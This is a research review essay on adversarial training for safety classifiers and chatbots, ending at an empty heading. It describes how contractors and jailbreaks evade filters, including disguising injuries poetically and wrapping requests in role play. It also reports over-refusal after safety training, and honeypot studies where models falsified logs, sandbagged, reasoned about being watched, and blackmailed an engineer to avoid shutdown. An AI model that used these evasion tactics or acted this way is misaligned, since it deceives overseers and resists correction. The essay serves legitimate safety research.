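This seems to contradict the paper's report that the classifiers caught nearly all such rewrites in validation. The difference is due to the threshold of 0.18%. A rewrite that scores 2% is well above it and gets rejected, but that score still rates the text as very likely safe, when text of this kind is usually injurious. Training had raised the scores only enough to exceed a very low threshold.

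### Why the attacks taught so little

One reason, in Ziegler's view, is that contractors had written borderline cases. Their instructions were to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the snippet, and the surest way was to make the injury barely visible. In one rewrite, John promises to send a text message about the weather if he manages to wound a man, and the continuation is a text from John about snow. A classifier can learn to reject such examples without learning anything about severe injuries such as exploding eyes. Ziegler thought that rewarding the contractors for writing severe injuries would have given a better chance of eliminating the worst failures.

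The broad definition of injury made this worse. Ziegler told AXRP that he would have preferred to use a broad definition for training and a narrower one for counting failures. The classifier would then learn to reject borderline cases, but missing one would not count as a catastrophe. Redwood used the broad definition for both, which left no margin for error on these cases.

The researchers also didn't retrain the classifier often enough. They retrained it only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, and the contractors kept reusing tactics that worked. Surge AI describes two of them. In one, the writer says that something must happen to prevent an injury, then says that it didn't happen. In the other, the writer describes the injury poetically, for example by writing "wine-colored wetness" instead of "blood". Had Redwood retrained after every small batch, these tactics might soon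 have stopped working, forcing the contractors to find others.

The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and Ziegler doubted that a model of that size could learn much from about 6,000 attacks. Repeating the attacks in the training data had almost no effect. In a comment on *Takeaways*, Quintin Pope reported that the much larger GPT-3 detected the exploding eyes when he told it to go through the text step by step, but not when he simply asked. Someone pointed out in reply that the tool had been used to tailor this text to Redwood's classifier. A fair comparison would require someone to attack GPT-3 with the same tool.

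Finally, Ziegler suspects that the classifier may have learned to recognise marks of the attacks, such as odd wording left by the tool, and to flag text containing them more readily. This possibility calls the main result into question, because fooling the classifier would then take longer even if it had become no better at detecting injuries. The contractors who tested the classifiers used the same tool as those who wrote the training examples, so the test could not rule this out. The manual attacks are only a partial check, because the training set included manual attacks too.

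However, the classifier cannot have learned these marks very well. If it had fully recognised the style of the rewrites, it would have scored each of them at around 79%, the share of rewrites that were positive, but it scored nearly all of them below 50%. The marks may still have raised the scores slightly, which would be enough for rejection at a threshold of 0.18%. To test this, contractors could put harmless snippets through the tool. If the final classifier rejected many more of them than the baseline did, it would be reacting to the style.

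### Failures of understanding and failures that require competence

Redwood might have learned little about the danger it had in mind even if the classifier had scored perfectly on this task. The classifier lets John's text message through because it is too weak a model to work out what the message means, and a more capable one would probably do better. Ziegler worries instead about catastrophes that a weak system can't cause by accident, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs on and making the monitoring look normal while it gains power. That risk grows as systems become more capable.

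Shlegeris had tried to separate the two kinds of failure at the start. He did not count a missed injury if the language model that wrote the story had not understood it either. To check the model's understanding, he let it continue the story. In one snippet, a character fires a gun at a man, and the next sentence says that the shot had the expected effect. The model continued as though someone had been hurt, so the classifier's mistake counted. In another, priests cast deadly spells at a character called Fil and "were successful". Smaller models continued as though nothing had happened to Fil, so Shlegeris did not count the mistake.

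The rule was difficult to apply because a model may continue the same story differently each time, and Shlegeris did not know how many continuations should mention an injury before the model counts as understanding it. He also acknowledged an argument against excusing such mistakes at all. A safety filter should perhaps reject whatever it doesn't understand, which requires detecting when it is confused.

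In *Takeaways*, Ziegler proposed a different task, in which the researchers could train the model that writes the stories rather than a filter, and count only injuries that the text describes vividly. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because it couldn't write such a description. A model that did fail would also be able to avoid failing, so training would only have to change how it uses that ability. Ziegler considers this a core reason for optimism about making AI safe. The work on the injury classifier can't show whether training reliably changes such behaviour.

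### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Two earlier studies tested whether more frequent updates would have helped. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, starting with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In each of three rounds, crowdworkers then wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the current classifier labeled safe, and the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. For comparison, other crowdworkers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a classifier to fool.

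The scores below are F1 scores out of 100 for offensive messages. A high score means the classifier catches most of them and raises few false alarms.

| Added training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| 3,000 ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| One round of attacks | 81.3 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
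| Two rounds | 78.9 | 85.3 | 55.5 |
| Three rounds | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

Training on each kind of message helped most with that kind. A model trained on three rounds of attacks scored 26 points higher on attacks than one trained on the same number of ordinary messages, but 4 points lower on ordinary messages. Training on the attacks also lowered the score on the original Wikipedia comments by 5 points. The attacks were a different kind of text, with far less swearing and, by the third round, much more use of "not".

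The latest classifier scored zero in each new round because the workers could submit only messages that got past it, so that score doesn't show whether the repairs worked. The workers succeeded less often in each round, which is a better sign of progress. Dinan and colleagues found that after the third round, the classifier still scored only 59.9 on new messages from that round, even though it had trained on others like them.

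In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected training data over 20 rounds. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote 550 statements per round under each of three conditions: with no model to fool, with a fixed model, and with a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts wrote the test of about 1,000 statements without trying to fool any model, so it did not favour models trained on statements written to fool a model.

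After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was still the most accurate. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against a target updated after each round made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, despite having slightly fewer examples. The model trained on attacks against an unchanging target came second. Updating the target therefore added to the benefit of training on attacks, which supports Ziegler's regret about updating so seldom.

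These findings may explain why a few rounds of attacks often give disappointing results. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kaushik and colleagues in which a single round improved accuracy only on other attacks. Early attacks cover a narrow set of weaknesses, while ordinary examples cover the basics. Over many rounds, attackers have to keep finding new weaknesses, and the statements in Wallace and colleagues' study became harder and more varied in vocabulary and grammar.

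Twenty rounds won't be the right number for every task, however. Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs so that the model would improve quickly, and they stopped when the gains began to level off. A filter for all of fan fiction would have much more to learn. Redwood's project had only three rounds and changed the form of attack each time, so by this standard it ended at the stage when attacks help ordinary performance least.

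Automated attackers have since made rounds much cheaper. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies the method to the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. An attacker program searches for answers that get a high score even though two scoring models together indicate high uncertainty. The researchers treated such answers as probably bad, which avoided the human labelling that Redwood needed. They added about 1,000 of them per round, retrained from scratch, and stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. This is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a different attacker. Redwood's classifier, for example, resisted attacks by its contractors better than attacks by Redwood's own researchers.

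*MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacker model and a defender model together, without separate rounds. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, the defender learns to answer them safely, and each keeps learning from the other. This removes the delay that let Redwood's contractors reuse their tactics. However, a program called Qwen3Guard both rewards the models during training and judges the defender's safety afterwards, so the test has the same blind spots as the training. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of a second judge, probably for this reason.

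An attacker may also stop succeeding because the model has learned a shallow defence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a language model that opens every reply with a refusal looks perfectly safe under ordinary evaluation. Further rounds of attacks on such a model would expose nothing to repair, even though it might never have learned to stop partway through a harmful answer.

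## A chatbot retrained on the prompts that most often break its safety training

Redwood paid people to invent attacks on its filter. Chatbot developers can now use public collections of tens of thousands of attacks, but any one model already resists many of them, so developers need to find the ones that still work. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, ranked attacks by how often the target model gave a harmful answer, then fine-tuned the model on the highest-ranked ones. They tested this on two small chatbots from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with about 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

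The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, often as role play or a hypothetical question, so that a chatbot answers what it would otherwise refuse. Gupta and colleagues took them from WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses, built by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how those researchers searched logs of real chatbot conversations for tricks that users had tried, and sorted about 105,000 examples into 5,700 clusters. Language models then rewrote plainly harmful requests, using two to seven of the tricks in each.

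WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as an elaborate role play that leads up to an innocent question. These prompts test for over-refusal, which is when a chatbot turns down harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

### Measuring hardness with 64 answers per prompt

Gupta and colleagues drew 5,000 jailbreaks at random and sampled 64 rollouts (responses) to each from the target model, at a setting that lets the answers vary. Three safety classifiers, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3, judged every response. A response counted as harmful if at least two of the three said so. The hardness of a prompt p is its harmful rate:

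hr(p) = (number of responses to p judged harmful) / 64

Suppose a prompt hides a request for illegal instructions in a long piece of fiction. The model gives the instructions in 24 of 64 responses, a harmful rate of 0.375, and declines or writes something harmless in the other 40. One of those 40, picked at random, becomes the training target, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to answer the prompt that way.

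For each prompt, the method needs at least one harmful response to correct and at least one safe response to use as a target. Of the 5,000 prompts, 2,607 never drew a harmful response from the 8B model and 5 always did, which left 2,388. For the 3B model, 2,504 never did and 8 always did, which left 2,488. The example prompt would rank in the hardest third of the 8B model's pool.

Nobody has to write the targets, because they come from the model's own responses, but the judges' mistakes matter most on the hardest prompts. Suppose 60 of the 64 responses to a prompt are harmful, and the judges miss 5% of harmful responses. They then pass three harmful responses along with the four safe ones, so the response picked at random to train the model has a three-in-seven chance of being harmful. If only one of the 64 responses is harmful, the risk is negligible.

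### Five training sets

Gupta and colleagues built five training sets for each model:

1. Hard: the eligible jailbreaks, ordered from the highest harmful rate to the lowest.
2. Random: the same jailbreaks in random order.
3. Control: the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, with the model's own answers.
4. Hard-Mixed: the Hard sequence, alternating with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.
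5. Random-Mixed: the Random sequence, alternating with the same harmless prompts.

The training target for each harmless jailbreak-like prompt was a response in which the model had not refused. Each jailbreak had the same target in every set, so Hard and Random differed only in which prompts the model had seen.

The researchers report results from halfway through each run, when the 8B model had trained on either the 1,194 hardest jailbreaks or a random 1,194 from the same pool. They argue that the remaining prompts in the Hard sequence are too easy to be useful. In their table of harmful rates, 741 of the easiest 1,194 prompts (62%) produced a harmful answer in at most three of 64 attempts, although the text of the paper gives 76%. They chose the halfway point after looking at these rates, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

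They then tested the models on three collections of harmful prompts and three of harmless ones. The first three columns give the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. The last three give the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

Results for the 8B model:

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | WildGuardMix attacks | ClearHarm requests | WildJailbreak harmless look-alikes | WildGuardMix harmless look-alikes | Ordinary harmless prompts |
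|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Control | 12.8 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Random | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Control, twice as long | 13.6 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 5.5 |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |

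Results for the 3B model:

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | WildGuardMix attacks | ClearHarm requests | WildJailbreak harmless look-alikes | WildGuardMix harmless look-alikes | Ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 21.8 | 5.1 |
| Control | 11.8 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 28.1 | 4.1 |
| Random | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 43.5 |
| Hard | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 55.1 |
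| Control, twice as long | 15.7 | 8.2 | 16.6 | 15.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Random-Mixed | 6.8 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 13.7 |
| Hard-Mixed | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 19.0 |

### Refusing everything that looks like an attack

Training only on the hardest jailbreaks cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to 2.1% for the 8B model and from 20.1% to 1.1% for the 3B model. It also made both models refuse at least 80% of the harmless look-alikes. The 8B model refused 32% of the ordinary harmless prompts, and the 3B model refused 55%. The Control runs raised refusals far less, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

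The result comes from the training set, where every jailbreak-like prompt was paired with a safe response, probably a refusal in most cases. A model can fit such data by refusing anything written in that style, without working out what the user is asking for.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found the same thing when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation. The model's average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training prompts were all political. But its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the wider safety gain from the rise in needless refusals.

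Mixing in harmless look-alikes repaired part of the damage in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. After Hard-Mixed training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the 8B model and 3.4% against the 3B model. The models refused between 49% and 73% of harmless look-alikes, and they still refused ordinary prompts about three times as often as they originally did.

How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak like those in WildJailbreak and the rest resemble the ordinary test prompts. In a million requests, Hard-Mixed training would prevent 64 harmful answers by the 8B model and cause about 98,000 extra refusals, or roughly 1,500 for each harmful answer prevented. A developer might accept that many refusals to prevent an answer that helps with a weapon, but not to prevent an insult.

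Over-refusal on this scale is avoidable, at least on familiar kinds of prompt. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts refused 54.4% of the harmless look-alikes. A model trained on all four types of prompt in the dataset (harmful and harmless direct requests, and harmful and harmless jailbreak-style prompts) refused 1.6% of the look-alikes and had an attack success rate of 1.7%.

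That experiment used far more data. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 500,000 examples, including 50,000 of each type, whereas Gupta and colleagues' 8B model was trained on about 1,200 harmless look-alikes. The starting points also differed. A version trained without refusals refused only 0.8% of the look-alikes, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused 22.4% before the extra training.

López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts to the training data, each a counterpart to a harmful one on the same subject. This cut refusals of new harmless counterparts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of the harmful versions also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The same program generated the training and test pairs, so refusals of other harmless prompts might fall less.

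It seems important for harmless training prompts to closely resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) varied how closely the harmless training data matched the patterns that trigger refusals. With a looser match, attacks succeeded less often but the model refused more harmless requests. The source of the answers may matter too. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to general harmless prompts with verified answers from the target model, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe answers rose slightly.

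### Is the mixed training strictly better?

Gupta and colleagues claim that the mixed runs offer "strictly better" trade-offs between attack success and over-refusal than any run without mixing, with a small increase in attack success. One model is usually called strictly better than another only if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. By that standard the claim is wrong, because both mixed runs have higher attack success on WildJailbreak than Hard and Random do.

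Hard-Mixed may still offer a better tradeoff than sending a random share of requests to the Hard model and the rest to the original one. For the 8B model, sending 68% of requests to the Hard version would give an attack success rate of 5.1% on WildJailbreak (0.68 × 2.1 + 0.32 × 11.5), the same as for Hard-Mixed. But this approach would refuse 64% of harmless look-alikes (0.68 × 83.8 + 0.32 × 22.4), compared with 49% for Hard-Mixed.

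The same calculation for both models and both jailbreak collections gives a less favourable picture (in per cent):

| Test and model | Attack success | Look-alikes refused by Hard-Mixed | Look-alikes refused with random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, 8B | 5.1 | 49 | 64 |
| WildJailbreak, 3B | 3.4 | 66 | 81 |
| WildGuardMix, 8B | 2.9 | 51 | 26 |
| WildGuardMix, 3B | 1.8 | 73 | 74 |

Mixing lowers the refusal rate by about 15 percentage points on WildJailbreak. On WildGuardMix, it makes almost no difference with the 3B model and does much worse than random routing with the 8B model. All the harmless training prompts came from WildJailbreak, so the models may have learned to recognise that dataset's harmless prompts better than harmless prompts in general.

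On WildGuardMix, the untrained 8B model does better than Random-Mixed on both measures, with lower attack success (3.2% against 4.4%) and half as many refusals of look-alikes. Hard-Mixed lowered attack success only from 3.2% to 2.9%, while refusals of look-alikes rose from 20% to 51%. The attack success rates change in steps of about 0.3 percentage points, which suggests the test has roughly 340 attacks, so 3.2% and 2.9% probably differ by a single answer. The untrained model already failed on few of these attacks, so training had little room to improve it.

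### The hardest half against a random half

Without mixing, choosing the hardest prompts made little difference. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 2.1% with Hard and 3.1% with Random for the 8B model, and 1.1% and 0.9% for the 3B model. Both selections had pushed the rate so low that there was little room for a difference between them.

With mixing, training on the hardest half made the models clearly safer than training on the random half, at 5.1% against 7.9% for the 8B model and 3.4% against 6.8% for the 3B model. But the models also refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes, at 49.0% against 30.0% for the 8B model and 66.2% against 52.4% for the 3B model. WildGuardMix shows the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier jailbreaks in the random half may teach the model finer distinctions, but they did not test this.

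Training on the hardest half might therefore just make the model more cautious, which a developer could also achieve by using fewer harmless prompts. A rough check is to send each prompt at random to either the Random-Mixed or the Random version of the 8B model. To bring attack success down to 5.1%, this combination would have to refuse 58% of WildJailbreak's look-alikes, while Hard-Mixed refuses 49%. The gap is similar for the 3B model, but on WildGuardMix the gaps are only two or three points. Selecting prompts by hardness seems to have a small benefit beyond extra caution.

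A random half of the pool includes about half of the hardest prompts, and this overlap between the two selections may hide a larger effect. Judging by the distribution of harmful rates, the average rate for the 8B model was roughly 38% in its hardest half and 21% in its random half. Comparing the hardest half with the easiest half would have been a clearer test.

The comparison also doesn't show that mining works better than no mining. Every prompt in the random half had already passed the first stage of selection, because it had produced a harmful answer at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who skipped mining would choose from all 5,000 prompts, more than half of which never produced a harmful answer from the 8B model. A true random-selection control would train on 1,194 prompts picked at random from the full 5,000. It would also show whether mining is worth generating 320,000 responses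 per model and judging each one three times.

Gupta and colleagues list one random seed and report no repeated runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. The Control results suggest it could matter. Attack success against the 3B model on WildJailbreak fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after training on ordinary harmless prompts, then rose to 15.7% after more training on them. That 3.9-point rise is larger than the hardest half's 3.4-point advantage. The advantage is still plausible, because the 8B model's Control results were steadier and the hardest half led on both models. But both models belong to the Llama 3 family, and another family might respond differently.

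### Rare failures that mining by frequency misses

Gupta and colleagues used 64 random responses to find weaknesses, but they tested the trained models on only one response per prompt, generated at the least random setting. This test can miss occasional failures.

The original 8B model's attack success rate was 11.5% on the WildJailbreak test prompts, but 48% of the 5,000 training prompts drew a harmful answer at least once in 64 attempts. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can send the same prompt many times. The researchers don't report whether the 48% figure fell after training, so the models may still occasionally give harmful answers to many of these prompts.

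The same three classifiers also selected the training prompts and scored the attacks in the final tests, so the tests have the same blind spots as the training. Using three classifiers reduces the effect of one classifier's quirks but does not help with mistakes they share.

Ranking prompts by how often they fail also puts the rarest failures last. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts has only a 6% chance of drawing one in 64 attempts, so it would probably count as safe. A prompt that draws harmful answers in two of 64 attempts enters the pool but falls in the easier half, so the Hard model has not trained on it by the reported checkpoint.

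Severity does not affect the ranking. A prompt that leads to an insult in 60 of 64 responses counts as far harder than one that leads to dangerous instructions in two of 64. Redwood's filter had a related problem, since most of the attacks it was trained on were borderline cases. Gupta and colleagues suggest including severity and the variety of harmful answers in future measures of hardness.

By requiring a safe response, they lost only 5 prompts for the 8B model and 8 for the 3B model. The loss can be serious with fewer attempts. López-Ávila and colleagues asked their model for one refusal per harmful prompt, with an instruction that encouraged it to refuse, and got no usable refusal for 8,009 prompts, about 20% of the total. These may be the hardest prompts in the set. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79. For prompts that always fail, Gupta and colleagues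 propose having a safer model write an answer, which the target model would then restate in its own words.

Hard examples can also be identified from signals inside the model, without counting harmful answers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) measures a refusal signal in models that reason before they answer. In some responses, the signal stays high during the reasoning and drops sharply just before the answer begins. The researchers fine-tuned on the examples with the largest drop and report safety gains comparable to those from selection by a language-model judge. Selecting examples by this drop could miss prompts that the model never detected as harmful.

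### Starting from a single successful jailbreak

Mining requires a large collection of attacks before training begins. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) instead studied whether a developer who has already released a chatbot can block a whole new type of jailbreak after seeing one successful example.

The researchers tried six known jailbreak strategies on three chatbots, each protected by a filter that checks incoming prompts. For each strategy, a language model read one successful example and made 1,000 attempts to write similar prompts for other harmful requests. Of the five defences they compared, fine-tuning the filter on these variants and ordinary user prompts worked best.

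Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new jailbreaks that used the same six strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of those strategies, such as the same trick in a different code. Average attack success was about 1.3% when the researchers trained the filter on the full number of variants of each example, but 12% when they trained it on repeated copies of each example instead. Repeating attacks had also barely improved Redwood's classifier.

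Even the altered versions belonged to one of the six strategies, so the experiment does not show how the filter would handle a seventh strategy. It also leaves over-refusal largely untested. Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep refusals at their original level and found only a minimal increase on ordinary user prompts. But they had trained the filter on prompts from the same source, and they didn't test harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, on which Gupta and colleagues' models did worst.

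The developer also can't respond until at least one attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. It suits cases in which each failure does little harm and the developer notices it quickly.

### Choosing examples that prevent forgetting

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing safety training, even when the new data are harmless. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. Gupta and colleagues' Control runs may be an example. After the 8B model was trained on ordinary harmless prompts, its attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 1.1% to 6.8% and then to 8.1%.

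A common remedy is to add some safety examples to the new data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which examples to add. Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, keeps only examples in which the response refuses a harmful request, then takes equal numbers from each category of harm, such as violence or fraud. The selection does not depend on how often the model fails.

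Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples. A separate model scored its answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without any safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random selection | Refusals balanced across harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
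| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Most of the improvement came from adding safety examples, whether selected or random. Careful selection helped most at 150 examples, which worked about as well as 200 random ones would have. Selection also helped on four other models, including Llama 3 Instruct, which started with safety training it could lose. With 100 added examples, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.70 with selected refusals and 0.83 with random examples (lower is better).

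According to the paper's abstract, adding 0.05% more data reduces harmfulness by up to 41%. The 41% matches a result in which a related selection method lowered the score to 1.39 with 100 added examples. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, so the abstract understates the amount of added data tenfold.

Pham and colleagues found that as they added more safety examples, the model refused more of the safe prompts in XSTest, while the gains in safety shrank. With 1,000 examples, random selection worked nearly as well as careful selection. The main benefit of careful selection may be that a developer can stop adding examples sooner, before the model refuses too many safe prompts.

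## Agents trained against deception and unauthorised actions

An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email, files or a code editor. Like a chatbot, it can give harmful answers, but it can also take harmful actions and then hide them. Developers can't safely wait for such failures in real use, so they write honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. A typical honeypot gives the model a goal, an unethical way to reach it and a reason to think that nobody will notice.

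Honeypots can serve as both hard training cases and tests. The results are difficult to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model may also learn to behave well only in situations that look like honeypots.

### Good behaviour and reasoning about the test

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models, used a set of honeypots to study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives later results for several of these scenarios, including:

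- Log Falsification. The agent records a value above the permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Its instructions push it strongly towards a goal.
- Sandbagging. The agent learns that a high score on a set of questions will stop its developers from deploying it, so it has a reason to answer badly on purpose.
- Impossible Coding Task. The agent gets a programming job that cannot be done and may falsely claim to have finished it.

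The researchers compared two versions of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The earlier version had been through reinforcement learning on capability tasks but no safety training. The later one is the version that OpenAI released (figures in per cent of samples):

| Scenario | Misaligned actions, earlier | Misaligned actions, released | Reasoning about grading or oversight, earlier | Reasoning about grading or oversight, released |
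|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 95.2 | 0.7 | 54.9 | 2.7 |
| Sandbagging | 1.7 | 10.8 | 23.5 | 54.5 |
| Impossible Coding Task | not given | not given | 62.1 | 58.3 |

The released model had almost stopped falsifying logs, but it underperformed on purpose more often than the earlier version did. The comparison reflects every change OpenAI made between the two versions, so it does not isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

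Even the large fall in log falsification could mean either that the model learned to report honestly or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the test while still acting on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which is true.

The researchers use the term metagaming for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. It includes evaluation awareness but is broader. For example, a model may consider whether a monitor would notice a broken rule without deciding whether it is being tested. During part of o3's training on capability tasks, the share of alignment-scenario samples with explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such scenarios. The researchers suggest that thinking about what earns a reward helps a model earn it, so heavy reinforcement learning may encourage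 the habit in general.

How much the model reasons this way also depends on the incentive. When the researchers reversed the sandbagging scenario, so that a low score would block deployment, the model's references to the evaluation no longer rose significantly over training. Recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour either. In a scenario where the model could falsify a survey about its own desire for power, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

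Written metagaming seems to be far rarer in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of replies sampled from ChatGPT traffic. These low rates are not surprising, because most ordinary requests offer no temptation to misbehave. But if a model behaves well only when it thinks about being watched, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave when it isn't thinking about that.

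### Near-copies of the test and explanations of good behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behaviour away. Its main measure is the average rate of misaligned actions in three honeypots, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the main model in these experiments, averaged 22%.

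The researchers attribute the misbehaviour to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. They think the model responded to unfamiliar situations by falling back on patterns from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more when the research sabotage scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

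Anthropic first tried training on scenarios similar in structure to the honeypots. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on these responses cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction that told the model, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training on the responses. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the opportunity to misbehave, and with the best instruction the rate fell to about 3%.

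Most of the results are in this table, where a token is a word or part of a word:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

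The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that the content of the responses matters. Both sets used the same kind of scenario, and the filter removed bad behaviour from both. The researchers got similar results when they cut each set to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the drop. But the reasons given in the responses may not account for the whole gain. In one quoted example, the assistant also planned to document the problem and use proper channels, so the instruction changed what it proposed to do as well as how it explained itself.

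The advice set in the last row looks much less like the test, because a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude wrote each request from a section of its constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave, and then revised the request. It then drafted a response and rewrote it to follow the constitution more closely. Rewriting the responses mattered most. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Skipping the revision of the requests made no clear difference, with a rate of 2%.

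Using dissimilar scenarios is therefore not enough to produce the improvement. The comparison between near-copies and advice also changes both the scenarios and the responses, because Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting of responses for the near-copies. Training on advice reached the same rate with 28 times less text, but some of that efficiency may come from better responses.

Other tests provide a stronger argument for the advice set. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on near-copies did not reduce misalignment on that assessment, even with 85 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem. Gharbi and colleagues' camera network improved a great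 deal when trained on patches like those it had failed on, but in that case the artefacts themselves were the problem, whereas blackmail in a test matters mainly as evidence of how the model might act elsewhere.

The released models show the same pattern. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on a single model.

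In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on a large set of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI characters who behave well. None of these targeted blackmail, but training on them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Broader training data seems to help even when the extra variety is superficial. In a separate experiment on the base model of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers added tool descriptions to some of the ordinary harmful requests used in reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the honeypots than it did without the descriptions.

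The low averages do not rule out rare failures. An average of 1% over three honeypots could mean 1% on each, or 3% on one and none on the others. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even a model with a rate of zero on their tests could take harmful actions in other scenarios.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

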